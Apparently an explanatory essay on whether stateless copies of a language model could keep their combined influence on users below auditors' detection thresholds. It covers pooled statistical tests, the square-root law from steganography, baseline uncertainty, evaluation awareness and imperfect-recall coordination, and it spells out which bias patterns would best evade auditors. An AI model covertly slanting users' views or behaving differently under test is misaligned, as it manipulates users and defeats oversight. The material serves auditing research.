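# Whether separate copies of a language model without shared memory can keep their total influence on users below detection thresholds

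## What would it mean for copies of a model to keep their total influence undetected?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to draft essays, look things up, write software and get advice. Millions of separate conversations can run at the same time, and by default no information passes between them.

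A model might favour some view so rarely or so faintly that neither the user nor an auditor would notice it in any one conversation. Over a very large number of conversations, this tendency might still shift what people think or do. The question is whether the total effect could be large enough to matter but spread too thinly for anyone to detect. Nobody has shown that any model in public use behaves this way, but researchers have measured several parts of the problem.

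### One model, many conversations

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An instance, or copy, is one run of the model in one conversation or task, and all instances of a model share the same weights. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2024) that every part of the system that serves the model loads the same weights file, which never changes.

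By default an instance is also stateless. It keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so it knows only its training and its present input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, makes clear how far this goes. Even within a single conversation, the programmer's software normally sends the whole history again with each new message, because the model has not kept the earlier turns. Programmers can also write some of Claude's earlier replies themselves, and the model carries on from those. An instance therefore has no private record of its own past to check the transcript against. (Some products add a memory feature, which passes information from a user's past conversations to later instances serving that user.)

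The weights fix a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each input. The rule uses probabilities because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

Under a low-rate policy, an instance of a model tries to influence the user in only a small share of conversations, or only faintly. For example, an assistant might lean towards one view, such as that nuclear power is a good idea, in one conversation in a thousand. The policy could produce this rate by giving a slanted answer with probability 0.001 on every occasion, or by slanting the answer every time a certain kind of question comes up, if one conversation in a thousand contains such a question. Copies don't need to communicate in either case, because each one carries the whole policy.

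In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its model to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that nudging people towards Claude's views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. They also warn that errors can repeat across conversations, which makes them harder to correct.

### Influence per conversation, per user and in total

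Suppose ten million people each have ten conversations a week with the assistant, and a slanted conversation moves the person in it by an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale of support for nuclear power.

Influence per conversation, averaged over all conversations, is then 2 points divided by a thousand, or 0.002 points. No survey of users after a single conversation would detect this. Influence per user is larger. A person with 520 conversations a year moves by about 1.04 points on average, though about 59% of users would have no slanted conversations that year. Aggregate influence is the sum, over all users and conversations, of the change the model causes in what users think, write or do. Here it is 10.4 million points a year, numerically equivalent to moving 104,000 people from one end of the scale to the other.

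The calculation is generous about the assistant's influence, because it assumes that every shift lasts and that repeated shifts add up in full. Whether the total matters also depends on what is being influenced. A one-point shift could decide a close referendum but would not change the result of a lopsided one. Aggregate influence includes honest persuasion as well as manipulation, so it counts cases where the assistant gives a user an accurate argument and the user changes their mind.

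*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to writing help, where the change is in how readers perceive a writer and the writer's opinions. The paper argues that with billions of requests for such help, even modest distortions could add up to consequential effects for society. The estimated total is only as reliable as the estimate of the average effect, because multiplying even a small average by billions gives a large number.

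### Inferring values from effects on users

A company or regulator can ask a model what it favours, but the reply shows only how the model answers that sort of question. Giving the model ordinary tasks and reading its responses is somewhat better. *IssueBench* (2025) does this on a large scale, with 2,490,576 prompts that combine 212 issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates for writing requests. The issues and templates both come from records of real conversations. AI regulation is one of the paper's examples. If a widely used model consistently wrote negatively about it, the model could plausibly sway users, and eventually society, against regulation.

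But slanted text does not guarantee influence. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained that how well a persuasive argument works depends on who reads it, what they already thought and the setting. The researcher's team therefore treats randomised controlled trials as the gold standard. These trials assign people to systems at random, so any later difference between the groups that is too big to be luck must come from the system.

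Suggestions can have a large effect on what people write, even when they feel in charge. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people writing essays with an assistant that suggested text as they wrote. How often topics appeared in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in how much space they took up in the finished essays. Part of this is because accepted suggestions become part of the essay, but the suggestions still accounted for 51% of the variation in the text people wrote themselves. The odds that a topic turned up in an essay were roughly four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. Some of this link may run the other way, because suggestions also follow what a writer has already begun to say.

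Using a model can change the positions people take in their writing as well as their topics. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question. Heavy users were also more likely to report that the result was less creative and not in their own voice.

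From findings like these, one can infer which way a model's policy pulls, much as economists infer what people prefer from what they buy. Inferring the model's values from its policy is a further and less certain step. A pull towards neutrality might come from training that discouraged taking sides, or merely from a habit of smoothing prose until no opinion is left, and the essays would look much the same in either case.

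Effects reveal a model's values imperfectly, but they are still worth studying, mostly because tests have a weakness too. A model can recognise that it may be under test, which is called evaluation awareness, and this can make it behave differently in the test than in use. Evaluation awareness is now common. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts showed internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, as the LessWrong contributor cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

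Recognising a test does no harm if the model then behaves as it would have anyway. Askell and Carlsmith ask for this consistency, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Cheema complains that Anthropic has offered little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a good test result is hard to interpret.

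An assistant's influence is harder to hide in ordinary use than in tests. If it drops its lean whenever it recognises a test, it passes, but the users it has influenced elsewhere remain influenced, and a researcher with the right comparison can measure the change. The assistant may also mistake ordinary conversations for tests, and each time it does, it behaves well towards a real user and loses some of its influence.

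### What counts as detection

Suspected influence should be measured against a baseline of what answers or users would look like without it. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays from 2021, before large language models were in wide use, as their baseline. They had a model revise the essays in line with feedback that humans had written at the time, and found large changes in content and meaning. In a randomised trial, the group without the assistant provides the baseline. Both kinds of baseline are hard to get for a deployed model, because people who avoid chatbots differ from people who use them, and many questions have no agreed neutral answer from which to measure a lean.

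Suppose the auditor has a baseline and knows that, without the lean, half of the assistant's answers on nuclear power would be favourable. If the lean affects one answer in a thousand at random, it raises the favourable share from 50% to 50.05%, because half of the affected answers would have been favourable anyway. In a sample of 1,000 answers, chance alone typically moves the share by one or two percentage points, about thirty times as much. If the lean instead depends on a kind of question that the auditor never asks, the sample will contain no affected answers.

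Random variation can make any test wrong in two ways, so auditors describe a test by two numbers. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test reports an effect when there is none. At a rate of 5%, an auditor who checked a perfectly unbiased model on all 212 issues in *IssueBench* should expect about eleven false positives. Power is the chance that the test detects a real effect of a given size. If a test had only a 10% chance of detecting a lean of a given size, finding nothing is weak evidence that no such lean exists.

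The detection threshold is the smallest departure from the baseline that a given test detects with a stated reliability, for instance with 80% power at a false-positive rate of 5%. It depends on the test as much as on the model. An auditor with 1,000 answers may miss a lean that another auditor would easily detect with a pooled test, which combines weak evidence from many conversations or users into one verdict. A claim that influence is undetectable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test, including who runs it, what data they examine, and how much of it they have.

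### Bias without a plan

Two assistants could both favour nuclear power in one conversation in a thousand, but for different reasons. The first acquired the bias by accident in training, perhaps because the texts it learned from praised nuclear power whenever a certain phrase occurred. The second learned something closer to a strategy, in which the model favours the outcome, represents the fact that people might be checking, and limits how often it gives slanted answers so as not to stand out. Because all copies of an assistant share its bias or strategy, a count of slanted answers can be the same for both assistants.

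Only a deliberate strategy requires any awareness of a detection threshold. An accidental bias would stay below the threshold on a given subject only by luck, and one would expect the same training to leave detectable biases on other subjects. The two could also differ when circumstances change. If auditors announced a larger test, copies following a strategy might adjust their influence, provided they could learn of the announcement, whereas an accidental bias should stay the same.

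It may not matter much to users whether a model's influence comes from an accidental bias or a deliberate strategy. The worry about AI regulation in *IssueBench* doesn't require the model to intend anything. Askell and Carlsmith allow that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of them. But the distinction matters a great deal for the remedy, because developers can hope to measure an accidental bias and train it away, while a model following a strategy might adapt to being measured.

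Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives some indication of how likely the strategic kind is. It rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as very unlikely in the models it covers. Misalignment here means goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend. Anthropic is judging its own products, and it lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. A slight bias on a single subject also might not count as severe or pervasive, so the rating offers only indirect reassurance about that kind of influence.

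### What a hidden policy would need

For the strategy to succeed, four things would have to hold together:

1. The copies act alike. If some push for nuclear power and others against it, the effects cancel. Shared weights make similar behaviour likely, but copies receive different inputs and cannot confer.
2. The rate is low enough. The departure from the baseline has to stay under the threshold of every test that someone actually runs, on the answers and on the users.
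3. The copies can hold to the rate. A stateless copy cannot count how many slanted answers the others have already given, or see how closely anyone is looking.
4. The total still matters. What is left after all this restraint has to change something in the world.

An accidental bias could meet all four conditions by luck, but a strategy has to meet them on purpose, and making either the second or the fourth easier to meet makes the other harder. If the assistant in the example cut its rate from one conversation in a thousand to one in a million, it would be far harder to catch, but its yearly total would fall from the equivalent of 104,000 people to 104.

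## How small must a shared bias be to escape a test that pools many conversations?

The number of answers an auditor can pool is the main factor in how far the assistant in the example would have to cut its rate to escape detection. The calculation is simplest when the auditor counts favourable answers about nuclear power and already knows what share would be favourable without the lean.

### The number of answers a test needs

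Suppose a model without the lean would answer favourably with probability p, and the lean raises this probability by e. An auditor collects N independent answers and calculates the share that are favourable. Chance alone makes this share vary around p. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 1.6 percentage points for p = 50% and 1,000 answers.

The auditor reports a lean if the share lies more than z_a standard errors above p. The choice of z_a sets the false-positive rate. A value of 1.645 gives 5%, because chance variation with the usual bell-shaped distribution goes that far above its centre one time in twenty. (This is a one-sided test, which looks only for a lean in favour of nuclear power.)

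A real lean moves the centre of the variation up by e. For the test to have 80% power, the new centre has to lie a further z_b = 0.842 standard errors above the alarm line, because then four samples in five land beyond the line. This means that e has to equal z_a + z_b standard errors, and solving for N gives:

N = (z_a + z_b)² p(1 − p) / e²

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a slightly longer formula that accounts for how random variation changes with the share. In its example, a manager wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise in a product line's defective share from 10% to 20%, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The longer formula gives a sample size of 102 items and the shorter one 77. For leans of a percentage point or less around a baseline of 50%, the two formulas give nearly the same sample size.

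With p = 50%, a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the short formula gives these sample sizes:

| Rise in the favourable share | Answers needed | Answers that the lean changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 15,500 | about 155 |
| 0.1 points | about 1.55 million | about 1,550 |
| 0.05 points | about 6.2 million | about 3,100 |
| 0.01 points | about 155 million | about 15,500 |

The 0.05-point row corresponds to the assistant that slants one answer in a thousand. Detecting its bias takes about two and a half times as many answers as *IssueBench* has prompts, all on a single subject.

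The number of answers an auditor needs depends more on the size of the bias than on how strictly the auditor limits false positives. Halving the bias quadruples the number of answers needed. An auditor who checks all 212 issues in *IssueBench* and wants only a 5% chance of even one false positive needs about three times as many answers per issue as an auditor who accepts eleven false positives.

### Why a constant rate is eventually found

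The last column of the table grows much more slowly than the one before it. The number of changed answers at the edge of detection is e × N, or about 1.24 × √N, so a hundred times more conversations allow only ten times more changed answers.

A shared bias of constant size gets easier to detect as answers accumulate. A 0.1-percentage-point bias has an 80% chance of detection in 1.55 million answers, 97% in twice as many, and over 99.9% in four times as many. To keep the chance of detection from rising, the bias would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pooled answers, which is hard for a copy that does not know N.

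The example assistant has 5.2 billion conversations a year. Suppose, very generously to the auditor, that every conversation contains one answer that the auditor can see and count. The detection threshold is then about 90,000 changed answers, or 180,000 slanted conversations, since half of the slanted answers would have been favourable anyway. The assistant slants 5.2 million conversations, about 29 times that threshold. If it slanted only 180,000, its total yearly influence would fall from the equivalent of moving 104,000 people across the whole scale to the equivalent of moving about 3,600.

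Even at that level, the test would detect the bias four times in five. The assistant would have to cut its total influence to about a seventh of that level to lower the chance of detection to 10%, which is not far above the false-positive rate.

Low-rate influence looks like a poor strategy against an auditor like this, but no real auditor sees every conversation, and few know the baseline exactly.

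### The same law in hidden messages

Researchers in steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking files, studied this problem well before it was raised about language models. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) describes a criminal who hides data in some of the many pictures on a computer. Investigators have a program that estimates how much hidden data each picture holds, but its estimates contain random errors. If they judge every picture separately, they will get many positive results even on an innocent person's computer, so they need to combine the estimates into one verdict.

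Ker analysed three pooled tests, and for each one worked out how the criminal could best avoid detection while hiding a given total:

- The sign test counts the pictures whose estimate is above zero. About half should be if there is no hidden data. A full picture adds only one to the count, just as a picture with a slightly positive estimate does, so the criminal does best to fill a few pictures completely.
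- The mean test averages all the estimates. The average depends only on the total amount hidden, so it makes no difference how the criminal spreads it.
- The likelihood ratio test fits a model in which some fraction of the pictures holds some amount of data, and compares how well this explains the estimates with how well "no hidden data" does. For very small totals, the criminal does best to spread the data thinly over every picture. Above a certain total, the best choice switches directly to filling a few pictures.

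Ker was surprised by how often hiding a little data in every picture is a worse choice than hiding a lot in a few. Against two of the three tests, spreading the data thinly is either no safer or riskier. Against the third, the likelihood ratio test, it is safer only when the total is very small. In experiments with 14,000 photographs, concentrating the data was safer against that test too, although spreading it over every photograph had begun to look competitive at the smallest total tested.

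Concentrating the hidden data in a few pictures is not always safe either, because, as Ker points out, a test that counts only extremely high estimates is quite sensitive to completely full pictures. The best way to hide data and the best test for finding it depend on each other. So for a language model, a small bias in each conversation is not necessarily the hardest pattern to detect.

Under all three tests, the total amount that someone can hide at a fixed risk grows only with the square root of the number of pictures, as long as the detector's errors are not too extreme. In the experiments, when hidden data took up a thousandth of the total capacity, the tests could find nothing by pooling 100 pictures and were unreliable with 1,000, but they improved rapidly with more.

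This left open whether a better test, or a better way of hiding, could improve on the square root. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) presents a simple version of the proof that neither can. Take n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability p, and let a hidden message change that probability to q for m of them. If m grows faster than √n, counting the 1s detects the message with an error rate that approaches zero as n grows. If m grows more slowly than √n, no test does much better than guessing once n is large. The auditor's problem is the same, with favourable answers in place of 1s, so a better test could change the constant 1.24 but not the square root.

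The bits in real files are not independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to data in which each element depends on the one before it (*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, 2009). Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested three real hiding methods, and the detectors' performance also followed the law (*The square root law of steganographic capacity*, 2008).

The same square root appears in radio communication. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied how much a sender can transmit to a receiver without a listener noticing the transmission. In n uses of a noisy channel, the sender can safely transmit on the order of √n bits. If the message grows faster than this, either the listener almost surely detects the transmission or the receiver cannot decode it.

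The law does not apply to steganography when files with hidden data have exactly the same distribution as innocent files. No test can then find the data, and the hidden total can grow in proportion to the number of files. This exception does not extend to influence. Such files can carry a message because the recipient shares a secret with the sender, but users share no secret with a model. If the model responded to every input with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased model, its aggregate influence would be zero. To have influence, it must depart from those probabilities somewhere, though not necessarily in the quantity that the auditor counts.

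### When an unbiased model would almost never do it

A favourable answer about nuclear power is weak evidence of bias because an unbiased model also gives many favourable answers. But suppose the assistant promotes nuclear power by inventing quotations from energy agencies. If an unbiased model almost never does this, a single case is strong evidence.

If the assistant does this at a rate q, the chance that n independent answers contain no cases is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a q of almost exactly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An auditor who finds no cases in 10,000 answers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

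In the example, if the assistant invents a quotation in one answer in a thousand, an auditor who checks 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding a slant at the same rate from the favourable share alone took 6.2 million answers, about 2,000 times as many. The square root no longer applies either. However many answers the auditor checks, at least one invented quotation is likely to turn up if about three are expected among them.

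Even if a sample contains no invented quotations, a heavily used assistant could still produce many. After 3 million answers without one, the rate could be as high as one in a million, which would allow about 5,200 cases in the assistant's 5.2 billion yearly conversations. This limit also applies only if the sample resembles ordinary use. If the model stops inventing quotations whenever it recognises a test, its test answers can't show how often it invents them elsewhere.

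The auditor also needs a program to flag the invented quotations, because nobody can read millions of answers. If the program wrongly flags one innocent answer in a thousand, the baseline rises from zero to 0.1%. With perfect flags, 30,000 answers would probably be enough to detect an assistant that invents quotations in one answer in ten thousand. With these flags, the auditor needs more than 600,000, even if the program never misses a real case. For rare behaviour, reducing false flags can therefore help more than collecting more data.

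### Rare and strong, or common and weak

Many audits produce graded scores instead of counts. An auditor might ask the model a million questions and score each by how far the model's answers depart from the baseline. The same total influence could come from a faint lean on every question or a strong lean on a few. Averaging the scores works well for detecting the faint lean but can miss the strong one, because the scores from the other questions dilute it.

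Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, developed a test for this situation from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by comparing the fraction of significant results with the fraction expected by chance:

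HC = √n × (fraction significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

A value of 2 or more suggests that something is going on somewhere in the collection. For the psychologist, the value is −0.43.

Donoho and Jin's version, called higher criticism, calculates this quantity at many significance levels instead of only at 5%, and takes the largest value. The test picks up many slightly raised scores at loose levels and a few very high ones at strict levels, so the auditor does not need to know in advance which pattern to expect.

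Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million scores with a standard deviation of 1 and raised the mean of one in a thousand by 2. Most of the raised scores are unremarkable on their own, since chance produces thousands of higher ones. Even so, in 100 repetitions the higher criticism values were clearly separated from those of collections with no raised scores. The average of all the scores rises by only two standard errors, so a test of the average with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the effect in about 64% of cases.

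There is a limit to what any test can find. Donoho and Jin write the affected fraction of n scores as n^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer effect, and the size of the effect as √(2r log n) standard deviations, so a larger r means a stronger one. For β between 1/2 and 1, the effect is detectable in very large collections if r is above a detection boundary:

- β − 1/2, when β is at most 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is greater than 3/4

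Higher criticism almost surely detects an effect above the boundary as n grows, but every method fails below it, even one designed for the effect's exact rarity and strength.

Suppose the assistant has a lean on only 100 of the million questions, so β is 2/3. The boundary then corresponds to a rise of about 2.1 standard deviations in each affected score. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large collections, and with a million scores the rise would have to be noticeably larger. But a test based on the average would need a rise of about 25 standard deviations in each affected score to detect the same lean with 80% power. Restricting a lean to a few subjects therefore hides it much better from an auditor who only averages the scores than from one who also looks at the extremes.

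An auditor could also check whether the highest score is too high to be luck. In the limit of many scores, this does as well as higher criticism when the effect is very rare, which for a million scores means fewer than about 32 affected ones. Between about 32 and 1,000, higher criticism can find weaker effects than this check can. When effects are weak, the excess of high scores is easiest to detect at around twice the size of the effect. Affected scores that high are rare, but unaffected ones are so much rarer that the excess stands out more than it does at the size of the effect itself.

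### Dependent answers, extreme scores and weak detectors

The sample-size formula assumes that answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Suppose an auditor draws prompts at random and collects 100 answers to each, and differences between the prompts account for 5% of the variation in the answers. The auditor then needs nearly six times as many answers as the formula gives, so detecting a 1-point lean takes about 92,000 answers instead of 15,500. Using more prompts with fewer answers each would recover most of the loss. Pooling still works with this kind of dependence but needs more answers, and Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved that the square root law can hold for dependent data.

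Extreme scores can change the square-root relationship. Averaging works because high and low errors tend to cancel, but if huge errors are common enough, a single one can outweigh thousands of ordinary scores. The detector in Ker's experiments made errors of this kind. By his formula, a hundred times as many pictures would then allow about 17 times as much hidden data to escape the mean test, instead of ten times as much. Yes-or-no counts avoid this problem because no single answer can count for more than one. The problem matters more for outcomes such as how much money users spend, where a few people can dominate the average.

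A detector may also barely respond to some items. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, discuss earlier experiments with up to 16,000 images in which the total data that could be hidden safely grew roughly as n^0.85, where n is the number of images. At that rate, a hundred times more images allow about 50 times more hidden data. This is because the detector barely responds to a fair number of images even when they are full, and the sender puts most of the data in those. The equivalent for an auditor would be conversations in which the scoring program cannot distinguish a slanted answer from a balanced one.

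In their new experiments, the exponent generally fell when the detector that checked the images was different from the one the sender had used to choose them, even when the checker's detector was not the better one. Depending on the pair of detectors and how aggressively the sender relied on its own, the exponent could drop to 0.5 or well below. An auditor who scores answers in several unrelated ways should gain for the same reason.

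When items differ, a larger batch can even be safer for the sender at first. In *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich studied a sender who hides data at a fixed rate per image. A larger batch is more likely to contain images that are hard to check, and the sender can move data into them, so detection may get harder for a while as the batch grows. Eventually it gets easier again, and the sender is caught. The sender looks over the whole batch before deciding where to put the data, which an instance that sees only its own conversation cannot do.

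### How an uncertain baseline sets a floor

Each of these problems slows the auditor down, but an error in the baseline can make the lean impossible to detect. Suppose the auditor knows only that an unbiased model would answer favourably between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The true figure is 50%, and the assistant's lean adds 0.3 points. With enough answers, the auditor can measure the assistant's share of 50.3% to any precision. But an unbiased model might have that share too, so the lean can stay hidden however many answers the auditor collects.

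To avoid flagging an unbiased model, the auditor can report a lean only when the share is clearly above 50.5%. If the true baseline is 49.5%, even a lean of almost one percentage point will go unreported.

Below this floor, the square-root law no longer limits the total number of changed answers. A bias of 0.3 percentage points changes three answers in every thousand, however many answers there are. Over 5.2 billion conversations with one countable answer each, that is 15.6 million changed answers, more than 170 times the 90,000 that would be at the edge of detection if the auditor knew the baseline exactly.

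Radio engineers call this floor the SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. To detect a faint signal by measuring total power, a listener needs to know how much of that power is noise. Suppose the true noise power could be up to a factor of ρ above or below its assumed value. The lowest possible noise plus a signal of ρ − 1/ρ times the assumed noise has the same total power as the highest possible noise alone. If the noise is uncertain by 10% (ρ = 1.1), a signal weaker than about 19% of the assumed noise can therefore stay undetectable however long the listener measures.

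*SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) shows that combining several receivers does not remove the problem. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the same formula to brain recordings to find the level below which longer averaging cannot reveal a consciously controlled signal.

A sender can hide more when the listener is unsure of the noise level. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) finds that the sender can then keep up a constant rate with a low probability of detection, although the rate has to shrink towards zero to bring that probability close to zero. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), the uncertainty comes from a third transmitter whose power keeps changing, so the listener cannot learn the noise level by measuring it at another time. The hidden total can then grow in proportion to n, whatever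 detector the listener uses. An auditor who takes a baseline from last year's answers or users faces a similar difficulty if opinions have changed since.

The square-root law holds again when the listener knows more, as long as that knowledge determines the noise level. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, gave the listener all the information it could physically obtain and proved that the safe total again grows as √n. Their proof requires the strength of the remaining noise to be known, and they explicitly exclude a fixed uncertainty about it. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, extended the law to many other kinds of noise, also assuming that the listener knows the distribution. The law depends much more on how well the listener knows the noise than on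 the noise's shape.

Ker ran into the same obstacle with pictures. On the 14,000 photographs in his main experiments, the detector overestimated the amount of hidden data by an average of only 0.00018 of a picture's capacity. On some other types of picture the error was 0.005 or more, fifty times the smallest hidden amount he had tested. Nobody had worried about errors this small when examining pictures one at a time, but a constant error of this kind looks exactly like a small amount of hidden data in every picture, so it caused many false positives in pooled tests of large collections.

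Ker considered two remedies. Investigators can assume a largest plausible error and subtract it, but then they cannot detect small hidden amounts. Or they can estimate the error from the pictures themselves. Hidden data concentrated in a few pictures then still stands out, but data spread evenly over all of them is absorbed into the estimate. Donoho and Jin did something similar with gene data. Their scores did not quite follow the distribution that theory predicted, so they rescaled them using the scores' own average and spread before applying higher criticism.

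For a language model, this partly reverses the earlier advice about spreading a bias thinly. When the auditor knows the baseline well, a faint lean in every answer is no harder to detect than a strong lean in a few, and averaging often reveals it. The faint lean is much harder to find when the baseline is uncertain, because it looks just like an error in the baseline, while the strong lean can still show up as a cluster of unusual answers.

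Some uncertainty about the baseline is ordinary sampling error, which more baseline data can reduce. Suppose an auditor compares the assistant's answers with 10,000 texts that people wrote before language models were common. Because of chance variation in those texts, the auditor could not reliably detect a lean of less than about 1.2 points, even with unlimited answers from the assistant. More old texts would lower this limit, but they would not correct the error that arises if people's opinions about nuclear power have changed since the texts were written.

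The best protection is to measure the baseline alongside the suspected influence. In a randomised trial, changes in public opinion affect both groups alike and cancel in the comparison, so the square-root law applies again. Because the auditor must estimate both shares, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 31,000 people in each group instead of 15,500 answers in all.

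## Why would copies that cannot communicate follow the same policy?

Copies of a model act alike mainly because they have the same weights, so each is equally likely to slant its answer to a given input.

### Where shared weights stop helping

Copies with the same probabilities can still give different answers. If two copies each independently slant one answer in a thousand, they will both slant their answer to the same question only once in a million times. This hardly matters for aggregate influence, because slanted answers add up whether or not they coincide. The copies only need to slant answers in the same direction and at the same rate, and their shared weights determine both for any given input.

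Copies with the same weights still receive different inputs. One user asks in Polish about nuclear power for a school essay, and another asks in English about an electricity bill. The copies can slant their answers in different directions, or slant one answer and not the other. If 80% of the slanted answers favour nuclear power and 20% oppose it, the net influence is only 60% of what it would be if they all favoured it.

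Shared weights also help little when different copies have to do different things. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) illustrates this with the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire writes to twenty people who cannot contact each other and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided only one person does. If the twenty reason identically and do not randomise, they will either all reply or all stay silent, and nobody wins in either case. Their best common policy is for each to reply with probability 1/20, which produces exactly one reply about 38% of the time.

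If the trillionaire had numbered the letters, the person with number 1 could reply while the rest stayed silent. Copies of a model can likewise divide a task when their inputs differ in a useful way. If their inputs are identical, their actions can differ only by chance, which makes it hard for them to reach a specific combined total.

### Choosing a policy for all copies at once

Copies could also reach a common policy by reasoning about what all of them should do. Game theorists study a closely related problem called imperfect recall, in which a decision-maker forgets things they once knew. The best-known example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver in a bar is planning the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving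 past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one the driver will not remember whether they have already passed the other.

The driver cannot plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because that would require telling them apart. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. But the driver can also continue with some probability p at each exit. The chance of getting home is then p(1 − p), the chance of ending up at the motel is p², and:

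expected value = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps here only because the same rule must apply at both exits. Someone who always notices when a situation repeats can always do as well without randomising.

Piccione and Rubinstein also mention Isbell's 1957 interpretation of such problems, which treats the forgetful decision-maker as an organisation of many agents. These agents have the same interests, act at different moments and follow the same instructions, perhaps because they have trouble communicating. Stateless copies closely fit this description. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the idea to AI, applying it to teams that share goals but communicate little and to highly distributed agents.

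Developers may even want an AI system to be forgetful. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that testing an AI agent in simulation works only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from real use, which requires it to forget whether it has been in a simulation before.

Training a language model can take the place of the driver's planning in the bar, so its copies can follow a common policy even if none of them has reasoned about the others.

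### Does the plan still look best at the exit?

Any instance that reasons about its policy does so in the middle of a conversation, like a driver reconsidering the plan on the highway. Suppose the driver planned to continue at each exit with probability 2/3 and now reaches an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two in three reach the second, so the chance that this is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3), or 60%.

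Suppose the driver also assumes that any new decision will apply at the next exit too. Keeping to the plan is then worth 1.6, while continuing with probability only 1/3 is worth 1.8. The driver therefore wants to abandon the plan, even though they have learned nothing unexpected and their goals haven't changed.

A new probability of continuing also changes the driver's belief about which exit this is, so the driver has to redo the calculation. Only a probability of 4/9 still looks best after this adjustment. Evaluated at the bar, that policy is worth about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

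Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a possible solution in which the driver takes their own behaviour at the other exit as given. If the driver would exit there with probability 1/3, as planned, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. They prove that the best advance plan always passes this test, but they do not think the reasoning behind the test is right in every case.

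*The Absent-Minded Driver* accepts that the driver weighs different considerations in the bar and on the road, but finds no paradox or inconsistency. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) classifies the replies and answers some of them. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) still describes the foundations of reasoning in such cases as controversial.

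For copies of a model, the dispute affects which policy they would reach more than whether they would share it. Copies with the same weights and input would tend to reason the same way, even when they reason badly. They could also share a poor policy that no copy has a reason to abandon alone. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an inferior plan persists because changing any one decision alone does not improve it.

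### Reasoning that others will reason the same way

Hofstadter's idea of superrationality is an argument for cooperating even when each player would earn more by defecting. In 1983, Hofstadter sent twenty friends a game in which each had to choose, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that one choice applied against each of the other nineteen players. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. A player therefore always earned more by defecting, whatever the others did, but each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and only $19 if everyone defected.

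Hofstadter argued that everyone should cooperate anyway. If reason dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to all rational players, so either all cooperate or all defect. This does not require one player's choice to influence another's. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 because arithmetic is the same everywhere.

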